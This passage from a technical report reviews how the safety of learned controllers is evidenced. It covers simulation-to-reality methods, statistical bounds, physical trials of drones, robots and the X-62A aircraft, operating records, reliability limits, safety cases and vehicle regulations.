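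SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among randomised simulators, has the weakness of all parameter randomisation, because simulators that all leave out steering delay won't disagree about its effects. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the variance between simulators is a sufficient penalty only if reality is close to the randomised simulators and the penalty's constant is large enough. The best argument for the method is that situations in which small parameter changes matter a lot are often dangerous for other reasons too. In a run of a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot was stumbling or flipping over. There is some evidence that the method also helps with missing physics. In a test where a simulated race car had dynamics that the training simulator left out, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to keep within the budget.

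As and colleagues then tested the controllers on hardware without further learning, running five trials per controller on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On both machines, SPiDR stayed within its safety budget, while ordinary domain randomisation, which had met the budget in simulation, exceeded it by a wide margin. SPiDR's walking robot completed every trial without falling, compared with 12% for RAMU, a competing method, at its default settings. On the race car, SPiDR also earned more reward than ordinary randomisation, which drove faster but often overshot the target.

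This is good evidence that penalising disagreement helps, because the comparison used the same machines and the difference was large. It is weaker evidence about how safe the robots are, because the budget limits only an average cost and each controller had at most ten trials.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a stage between simulation and reality for robots that navigate indoors by camera. This "lab" stage is more realistic than the first simulator and has stricter safety requirements. The robot has one controller that pursues the task and a backup that learns only to avoid collisions. A third network estimates how dangerous the current situation is, and the backup takes over when the estimate passes a threshold. Both the backup and the danger estimate are learned, and the backup has no verified safe region, so switching to it does not by itself guarantee safety.

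The guarantee comes from statistics over environments, by a method called PAC-Bayes. Training produces a probability distribution over controllers instead of a single one. The designer fixes an initial distribution $P_0$, then adjusts it to $P$ using $N$ sample environments. In a standard form of the theorem, with confidence $1 - \delta$, the failure rate in new environments exceeds the rate in the sample by at most

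$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL term measures how far the adjustment moved the distribution, so heavy tuning to the sample weakens the bound. With 1,000 environments, a KL term of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$ (illustrative values), the allowance is about 10 percentage points.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* gives lower bounds of 70% to 90% on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. These bounds are modest, which makes them more believable. A bound of 90% still allows failure in one in ten new environments. The bounds also cover only environments drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so they apply to real offices only to the extent that the lab stage resembles them. Hsu and colleagues tested the robot in 10 real indoor spaces, which is a useful check on that resemblance but a small sample.

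*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) derives an explicit formula for a narrower problem. Many robots have a fast low-level controller underneath the learned one. In a drone, the learned controller chooses a thrust and a tilt, and the low-level controller turns the rotors to produce that tilt. To save computation, designers often train on a simplified model in which the drone tilts instantly. The real drone takes time to tilt, so it may cross a boundary that the simplified one stays within.

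If the learned controller has a failure probability of at most $\delta$ in the simplified model, Rabiei and colleagues prove that on the full model

$$\Pr(\text{safe for the whole run}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

The initial tilt error is $e_0$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step. $D$ is the total amount by which the commanded tilt changes over the run, and $\beta$ measures how much of each change becomes new error. $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's next position and velocity. The proof adds up, over the run, the chance that a tilt error makes the full model behave differently from the simplified one.

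With the invented values $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $e_0 = 0$, the drone is safe with probability at least 95% if $D = 0.2$. If $D = 5$, the formula subtracts 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. Because $D$ grows for as long as the commands keep changing, the bound is useful for short or smooth flights but soon becomes uninformative for long, agile ones. Designers can strengthen the guarantee by improving the low-level controller or penalising jerky commands in training.

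Rabiei and colleagues simulated a drone that had to stay on one side of a boundary, using 100 starting states for each setting of the low-level controller. Violations occurred only when that controller was both slow and poorly damped, which was also when the tilt errors were largest. This supports the general idea behind the theorem but doesn't test its formula, because they don't report values for the constants. The training program also limited the average share of unsafe steps to 2.5%, or an average of five in a 200-step run, whereas the theorem limits the expected number in a whole run to $\delta$.

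The bound covers only the part of the gap that comes from how quickly the drone tilts. It assumes that the simplified model is otherwise exact, so a wrong mass, a gust of wind or a faulty position sensor would each need its own allowance. The experiments don't include any of these, and they don't use a physical drone.

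## Physical trials and operating records

A physical trial includes conditions that the designer of a proof or simulator did not think of. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017; journal version 2019) give an example in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They let a small drone learn to fly near the floor under a safety filter that came with a proof, then switched on a fan to create a disturbance the proof had not accounted for.

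### A fan outside the model

The safety analysis uses only the drone's altitude and its vertical speed $v$. It models vertical acceleration as

$$\dot v = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d,$$

where $u$ is the motor command, $k_T$ and $k_0$ are constants that the researchers measured with the drone on a scale, and $d$ is everything the model leaves out. The altitude must stay between 0 and 2.8 metres. Before the flight, a program assumes that $d$ will take the worst value in a stated range at every moment. For each altitude and speed it calculates $V$, the safety margin that the drone can still guarantee under that assumption. The learner controls the motors while $V$ is positive, and a safety controller takes over when $V$ reaches zero. This is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which is practical here because there are only two state variables.

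In the first test, the range for $d$ was ±1.5 m/s². The learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the drone went into free fall until the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed its target path, without having crashed.

For the fan test, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter drone and a range of ±2 m/s² for $d$, which amply covered the model's errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they turned on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The drone needed extra control effort to stay level and hold its sideways position, which disturbed its vertical motion. It hit the ground several times with the safety filter running. If the rest of the proof's assumptions held, $d$ must have gone outside its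 range.

No simulation of the equation above would have predicted this, because the equation has no sideways motion for a fan to affect.

### Checking the model during the flight

Fisac and colleagues flew the same test with a program that checks the assumption about $d$ in flight. The full procedure works like this:

1. Measure the drone's acceleration and subtract the model's prediction. The remainder is a measurement of $d$ at the current altitude and speed.
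2. Fit a Gaussian process to these measurements, which gives an estimate of $d$ and a standard deviation for every altitude and speed.
3. At each altitude and speed, take the interval $[d_-, d_+]$ that contains $d$ with 95% probability. Calculate $V$ and the safety controller on the assumption that $d$ stays inside it.
4. Keep measuring during the flight, and update the estimate to a new mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.
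5. Calculate the probability that $d$ is still inside the old interval, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\lambda = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right).$$

6. If $\lambda$ falls below a threshold, give control to the safety controller, even if $V$ is still positive. Return control to the learner when $\lambda$ recovers.

Suppose that the original estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98. New measurements near the floor then move the estimate to 0.8. The probability that $d$ is inside the old interval drops from 95% to 64%, and with a threshold of 80% the safety controller takes over. (These numbers are invented.)

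In the fan test, the program kept the interval fixed at ±2 instead of recalculating it. The check soon showed that the airflow near the floor did not fit the model. The safety controller pulled the drone away, and the drone stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

The check also caught an error in the Gaussian process itself. In another flight, the program recalculated the interval from only 10 seconds of data and made it too narrow, so the calculated safe set was too large. As the drone descended, its measurements kept coming close to the edge of the interval, and the safety controller repeatedly turned it back. A new calculation from 20 seconds of data gave a more conservative safe set, and the drone resumed its low passes.

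The check guarantees only that, with probability at least $\lambda$, the safety controller's action will not reduce $V$ at the drone's current state. This guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger check, which needs the probability that the interval is correct everywhere along a boundary in the state space. They didn't use it in flight because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time.

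The fan's position also helped. Its effect grew as the drone descended, so the program measured a mild disturbance before the drone reached a dangerous one. A gust that hit at full strength when the drone was 10 centimetres above the floor might have left no time to react. Fulton and Platzer's monitor has the same weakness.

Fisac and colleagues show one flight with the check and one without it, and don't report how often they repeated either. The crashes refute the claim that the unchecked filter keeps the drone safe near a fan, but one successful flight is much weaker evidence that the check would work next time.

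### Small physical samples

Physical trials are usually few because they take people's time and can break equipment. For *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers flew a small aircraft at virtual targets, six times at a stationary one and eight times at a moving one. They had learned from earlier flights that the controller was receiving measurements 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50. They also suspected that one oddity came from a poor estimate of the target's position, but they couldn't confirm it because they hadn't logged the estimate.

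The difference in size between simulated and physical samples is especially clear in *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026). Its controllers learn by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the testing problem is the same. DexDICE copies the fast driving in one set of human demonstrations while trying to stay within the behaviour shown in a second, careful set. Seo and colleagues first ran 250 trials per method in a simulator calibrated to their wheeled robot, to screen out controllers that might damage it. They then ran 10 trials per method on the robot, which had to reach a goal past two obstacles.

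DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials and never came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle, the limit for a violation. The next-best method, DemoDICE-U, reached the goal in 8 trials and spent 0.69% of its time within that distance. By the zero-failure bound, 10 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure probability as high as 25.9%, compared with 1.2% for 250 such trials. The trials are also weak evidence that DexDICE succeeds more often than DemoDICE-U. If the two methods were equally good and two of the 20 trials failed, both failures would be DemoDICE-U's 24% of the time by chance.

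The time spent too close to obstacles distinguishes the methods better because it uses every measurement in a trial. However, all the trials took place in one arena with one layout. The paper proves that an ideal version of the controller never enters the unsafe region, but as Seo and colleagues point out, the robot ran an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

### SEVI: counting failures during training

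*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports its physical trials much more fully. A robot arm learns by reinforcement learning to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot. An unsafe event is one that would call for human intervention, such as pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area. Before each action, a neural network estimates the risk of a future unsafe event and how much data supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or too little data supports the estimate, a recovery controller trained on 200 human demonstrations of backing away from risky situations acts instead.

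Shithil and Liu trained each method on the real arm in three independent three-hour sessions, and counted unsafe events throughout. After each session they ran the finished controller 50 times. These are some of the averages, with standard deviations for the unsafe events:

| Method | Success of finished controller | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer (SERL) | 71% | 56 ± 7 |
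| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 70% | 37 ± 6 |
| Recovery based on estimated risk alone (SQRL) | 68% | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI | 83% | 15 ± 4 |

The three sessions test the training method and not just one controller, as separate training seeds would. Three is a small sample, but the difference is large enough that the 95% confidence intervals for the average don't overlap, at roughly 5 to 25 unsafe events for SEVI and 28 to 42 for SQRL. Counting unsafe events during training matters because the robot can cause damage before anyone evaluates the finished controller. Many papers report results only for the finished controller, which would have made SERL look slightly better than SQRL here.

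SEVI was safer, but it still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. In a separate test, its risk network recognised 82% of unsafe attempts under familiar conditions, but only 57% when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the layout of the cables. They state that the method doesn't guarantee zero violations. The finished controller failed in 17% of its evaluation runs, but they don't separate harmless failures from unsafe ones.

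### Flight tests of learned controllers

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers took place on the X-62A, a US Air Force test aircraft modified from an F-16. The work began in simulation, where a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a dogfight in August 2020, according to DARPA. The X-62A then made 21 test flights for the same programme between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

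Kohler (2024) gives the Air Force's account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose encounters between the X-62A and a piloted F-16, which came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent but never had to during the dogfights.

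That is a real achievement, but it is hard to derive a failure probability from it. Kohler doesn't give the number of dogfights or say whether the pilots disconnected an agent on other flights. There is also no count of how often protective software changed or blocked an agent's action. If that happened often, the clean record is mostly evidence about that software. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* adds that the team encoded safety algorithms for the agents, and that officials withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons. For assessing safety, data on the interventions and on how close the aircraft came to each limit would be more useful than the win-loss record.

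The Air Force later tested a safety filter on the same aircraft, and this time the engineers published far more. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew, and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft safe. As the predicted margin $h$ shrinks, the filter blends the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup a weight of

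$$e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how early the backup begins to act. The pilot has almost full control when $h$ is large and none when it reaches zero. In one test the pilot tried to push through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them, although it bobbed up and down near the limit.

The limit on acceleration did not hold exactly. The model assumes that the acceleration $N$ felt by the pilot follows the command $u$ with a simple lag:

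$$\dot N = \frac{u - N}{\tau}.$$

Under this equation, if $N$ starts below 4 g and $u$ never exceeds 4 g, then $N$ can't exceed 4 g, so the filter simply capped the command. On the real aircraft, $N$ exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the actuators respond in a more complicated way than the equation assumes. The theorem was correct, but this assumption was slightly wrong, and the overshoot in flight showed the effect of that error. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command a little lower or using a better model of the actuators. They state in the introduction that the filter satisfied the constraints in all tests, so a reader who stops there would miss the overshoot, which is the most informative result.

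Little is publicly known about how the learned agents in these flights were protected, and the well-documented filter was tested with a human pilot instead. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a reinforcement learning controller with a filter of this kind, but only in simulation, on a model of the X-62A built from flight data. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested the combination on physical drones that stood in for spacecraft.

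Flight experience is growing. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. DARPA (2026) describes a human-supervised agent flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet.

Learned controllers have also flown in space. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a controller that learned in simulation to point a small satellite, and compares its performance in orbit with that of the satellite's usual controller. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot on the International Space Station in the APIARY experiment on 27 May 2025.

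Such demonstrations are easy to overcount. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), two publications about the space station robot describe the same demonstration, and another mission tested the onboard software without giving the learned controller closed-loop control. The survey recommends that researchers report how much authority the controller had, what supervised it and when operators intervened. The same information would make the X-62A's record much easier to use.

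### Controllers in daily use

Trials last hours or days, while a controller in regular use builds up a record over years. Data-centre cooling is one of the best-known examples. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that had begun to control the cooling in several Google data centres directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the settings with the lowest predicted use among those that meet the safety constraints. Because it optimises over predictions from a learned model, it is closely related to the controllers in this report but is not a standard example of reinforcement learning.

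The system discards actions when its confidence in them is low. It checks each remaining action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks the action again before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its conventional rules. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which reduced the energy savings. Those savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months.

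A single site that makes one decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, which is far more exposure than any robot trial described above. But the announcement doesn't give total operating hours or the number of constraint violations or returns to conventional control. An outsider can conclude that the system works well enough for Google to keep using it, but can't calculate a failure rate.

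*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at two other facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Cooling suits learned control because buildings warm slowly, so a conventional controller usually has time to correct a bad setting. Controlling a car that travels 16 metres every second is a much harder safety problem, and a good record in a data centre is little evidence that a learned controller would be safe in the car.

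### Why a record can't show a very low failure rate in advance

Two 1993 papers on critical software describe a limit on what even a complete, failure-free record can show. The zero-failure bound applies to hours as well as runs. If failures occur at a constant rate, $T$ hours without a failure support an upper bound of about $3/T$ failures per hour at 95% confidence.

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion hours. Showing from trials or operating records that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for one machine running continuously. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such rates before the software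 enters service.

Redundancy would reduce the testing needed if the redundant programs were known to fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program takes about 300,000 hours, which a fleet could manage. But Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. The same problem affects a learned controller with a safety filter, because both fail together if they read the car's position from the same faulty sensor.

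Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian starting point. For somebody who begins with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another $s$ hours after $t$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

If a controller has run for a million hours without failure, that record alone gives it only a 50% chance of running a million more without failure. Any greater confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as a proof or an understanding of the design.

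The formula also suggests that the best practical response is to start with a few machines under close supervision and expand the fleet in small steps, each supported by the record so far. After a million hours without a failure, for example, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one is 99%. Expanding gradually limits the harm from an unknown fault, but it doesn't prove the billion-hour claim, and some people are exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

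### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have accumulated far more public exposure than the other systems in this section. Companies combine learned components with maps, conventional software, remote assistance and other safeguards, so the cars' safety record reflects the whole operation, not a reinforcement learning controller alone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

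That is a lot of data for injury crashes. If comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance (an invented number), the cars would have had about 180, and random variation would typically change that count by only about 13. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for a difference this large. The remaining doubts are mostly about the comparison, such as whether the human figures come from the same kinds of road. Waymo did the analysis itself, so outside checks are valuable.

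Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, a rate no worse than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's total is therefore only about enough to show that its cars match human drivers on deaths, and only if there were none. Showing an 82% reduction with the same method would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

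On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

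The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. The crash statistic counts injuries, so it doesn't change when a car drives into a closed road and hurts nobody. An average over all miles is also weak evidence about rare situations. If one mile in 100,000 passes a freeway closure, 270 million miles include only 2,700 such miles.

It also matters that several cars made the mistake. Human drivers make many of their errors separately, but cars with the same software can all make the same error in the same place. A fleet's miles are therefore not fully independent, and the record of thousands of cars can be closer to that of one driver in thousands of places than to that of thousands of drivers.

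### Software updates

An operating record is also evidence about particular software, and companies change their software often. On a strict reading, the count of miles restarts with each update. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every eight weeks, so that each version drives 40 million miles. If there are no deaths in those miles, they support an upper bound of 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about seven times the American average. No single version would drive enough miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver on this measure, even if the total across versions looked good.

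Some of the record remains useful after a software change, because most of the software and nearly all of the car stay the same. How much depends on what changed. If an engineer corrects one rule for reading road signs, engineers can examine which situations the correction affects, and the record from other situations remains useful. Retraining a neural network can change all its parameters, so its behaviour may shift in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. The X-62A is an extreme case because its team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

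The company's history of updates is also evidence. If none of 50 updates made the system less safe, the zero-failure upper bound on the share of harmful updates is 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The sample size is 50, regardless of how many miles the cars drove between updates. The bound also assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones and that the company would have noticed a harmful update. Such harm is difficult to notice if it is a small rise in a rare kind of crash.

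Engineers can also run the new version through recorded drives in a simulator and look for places where it behaves differently from the old one. This is a good way to catch old mistakes that have returned. But if the new version brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would have reacted. The simulator must supply that reaction, so the result again depends on the simulation-to-reality gap.

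Some designs base their safety evidence on a component that stays fixed when the learner changes. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight test, the learner changed throughout the flight while the safety controller stayed the same, and the proof for the safety controller made no assumption about the learner. Updating the learner therefore doesn't invalidate the proof, but it can change how often the safety controller intervenes and which states the drone visits. A count of successful flights from before the update thus applies less readily to the updated system than the proof does.

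## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Proofs, simulated runs and test drives support different parts of a claim that a car is safe. Engineers combine this evidence in a document called a safety case. It starts with a main claim about one system in stated conditions, then gives sub-claims that together should make the main claim true. For each sub-claim, it presents the evidence and explains why that evidence is enough. A careful safety case also lists defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine.

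Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses the Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that links them, and rounded rectangles hold context such as the operating environment. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support, so readers can see where the argument is unfinished.

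### A safety case for a lane change

Take this invented top claim for a learned controller:

> On dry motorways, at 60 to 110 km/h and in crosswinds of up to 10 metres per second, version 7 of this controller completes at least 99.9% of lane changes without a collision and without forcing another driver to brake hard.

A reasonable argument for it has five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater | Does one simulated case bear on it? |
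|---|---|---|---|
| The specification captures safe driving | Hazard analysis, traffic rules, a review of the reward and cost | The car stays within its limits but cuts in front of a motorcycle | No, unless it happens to expose a mistake |
| The simulator is accurate enough for this use | Paired simulated and real lane changes | All the real drives used new tyres | No |
| The controller meets the specification across the operating conditions | Proofs, random runs, directed search | Nobody simulated a gust during a late change of plan | Yes, at one point |
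| A runtime monitor catches departures from the assumptions in time | Deliberately introduced faults, timing measurements | The car leaves its lane before the monitor reacts | Only if the case includes a departure |
| Physical trials agree with predictions | Predictions written down beforehand, then trials | The engineers adjusted the simulator after seeing the results | No |

The simulated lane change of Mustafa and colleagues is relevant to two of these sub-claims. It shows the controller meeting some version of its constraint in one situation and a monitor responding to one change in dynamics.

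The monitor needs its own evidence because detection takes time. In the invented lane change used earlier to explain falsification, the car moves sideways at up to 2.4 metres per second. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect a loss of grip, the car can move 0.48 metres sideways before detection, more than half of the 0.9 metres available.

Comparing trials with predictions can reveal a faulty argument even when nothing goes wrong on the road. Suppose the safety case predicts that the monitor will intervene about twice in 1,000 lane changes, but it intervenes 40 times in the trials. Even if every car stayed in its lane, at least one of the other sub-claims is probably false.

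Suppose engineers treat the specification as settled and split the permitted 0.1% of failures in two. At most 0.03% of simulated lane changes may have a safety margin below 0.25 metres, and at most 0.07% of real ones may stray more than 0.25 metres from their simulated counterparts. By the zero-failure bound, supporting the first limit takes about 10,000 simulated runs with no violation, and supporting the second takes about 4,300 paired real lane changes with none. But 2,995 real lane changes without a failure would support the 99.9% figure directly, and with higher confidence. The simulator therefore saves no driving for a single version of the controller. It is worthwhile if engineers can reuse the gap measurements for later versions, if they can use a physical argument to bound the gap with less sampling, or if some of the conditions are too dangerous to stage on a road.

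### When a simulation may count as evidence

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets requirements for the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulation programs that a manufacturer uses. The main requirements are below, with invented examples for the lane change.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | For the lane change |
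|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Describe the test objective, the modelling assumptions and their limits | "Predict sideways position on dry roads at 60 to 110 km/h" |
| Validation data | Show that the data cover the functions being simulated, and set acceptance thresholds | Paired drives, with a limit of 0.25 metres |
| Uncertainty | Estimate errors in the inputs, parameters and model structure, and carry them through to the result | A range for tyre grip, and a second tyre model for comparison |
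| Version control | Store every toolchain version that produced certification data, and trace each result to its version | Run 4,812 came from release 3.1 |
| Physical tests | Accept that the authority may physically test the complete toolchain | The authority repeats some of the drives |

The manufacturer must add a safety margin where the results are uncertain, find out which parameters affect the results most, and be able to repeat any random run exactly. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority.

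Under the regulation, approval tests may not rely solely on computer simulation, even if the simulator is credible. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For a vehicle that changes lanes, these include merging where a lane ends and merging into an occupied lane. The conditions include a motorcycle approaching from behind, a vehicle alongside that blocks the change, and another driver moving into the same gap. The published lane change took place on an empty road, so it did not test any of these conditions.

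The rules set no numerical accuracy threshold, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies one. They also require the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain behaves the same way in unchecked situations. I doubt that any selection of scenarios can ensure this, because in the ManiGuard comparison, simulated and real violations roughly agreed in the original scenes but diverged badly when the scenes shifted slightly.

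In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules. The original scheme had capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The amendment began lifting this cap, first for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h, and left the credibility rules unchanged.

The UN's vehicle standards forum went further in June 2026, when it adopted the first global rules for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet credibility criteria, and must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules are set out in UN Regulation 185 and in Global Technical Regulation 26, which is for countries, such as the United States, that belong to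 a separate agreement.

Both draft regulations centre on a safety case. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. It did include qualitative ones, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Two weeks before the vote, *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

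How strict this is will depend on documents that regulators are still writing. According to records on GlobalAutoRegs, a guide to interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027. A second phase of work is scheduled to start in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Its topics include test credibility, safety cases and "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan's paper on such systems lists concerns about reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. These concerns also apply to many learned controllers.

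Adoption of the global regulation does not by itself change national law. The US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each country in the separate agreement decides through its own process whether to take up the regulation, and gives written notice if it can't. A different United Nations regulation covers driver assistance systems, which help a human driver steer and brake, and it also has an annex on toolchain credibility.

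NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* is older than the EU rules and applies to any simulation that informs an important decision. It requires a stated intended use, comparison with reference data, and version control of the model and its data. Results must come with an estimate of their uncertainty or a clear statement that none was made. The report to the decision-maker must also include a warning about any broken assumption and any use outside the model's limits. Unlike the EU rules, the standard covers the simulation and not the approval of a vehicle, so it doesn't require a physical test of the finished system.

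Aviation guidance fits reinforcement learning less well. In March 2024 the European aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance. Applicants must define the operating conditions, justify their data, estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs, and control its versions. They must also verify the model after training and again in the form that runs on the aircraft's hardware. A joint committee set out to write a standard, named both SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, starting with supervised models trained before flight. That initial scope also excludes controllers that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

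### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, engineers can examine the data the model learned from. A reinforcement learning controller generates its own data as it acts, and the reward determines which behaviour it learns, so the safety case has to justify the reward.

A controller might lose one point for each second it waits to change lanes and 100 points for a safety violation. If a tight gap is available now and a safe one will open in 20 seconds, the controller loses 20 points by waiting. By taking the tight gap, it loses on average 100 points times the probability of a violation, so it scores higher by taking the gap whenever that probability is below 20%. The two weights therefore imply accepting up to a one-in-five chance of a violation to save 20 seconds, which the design team may not have intended.

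Bragg and Habli argue that an overly protective reward and cost remove the benefit of learning, while overly liberal ones increase the risk. They add that excessive constraints can also reduce safety. For instance, a heavy penalty for being near a lane line could make a car hesitate halfway through a lane change.

Their proposed safety case is for systems that keep learning in use. They argue that the system is always in one of four conditions: in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or already in that state. The structure is sensible, but they leave the supporting evidence outside the paper's scope. If engineers freeze the controller before deployment, the claim about safe changes matters mainly when they release an update.

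*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes another way a reward can mislead. A programmer may believe that a robot has learned to reach the goal square on a grid when it has actually learned to reach a green square, because the goal was always green in training. The paper recommends explicit tests for such problems. For the lane change, testers could move or remove any feature that always accompanied a safe gap in the simulator.

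The most detailed procedure comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide argument templates and a process for producing the evidence that fills them. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the method to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. It has six stages:

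1. Define the system, its environment and its safety requirements.
2. Translate these into requirements for the learned controller.
3. Write plans for training, internal testing and verification, in place of the fixed datasets of the original method. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. Train the controller, and log the design choices, including the reward and any cost function.
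5. Verify the controller under the separate team's plan.
6. Test it inside the complete system, and log sequences of faulty behaviour.

If a requirement fails, the engineers go back to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. These are the results:

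| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

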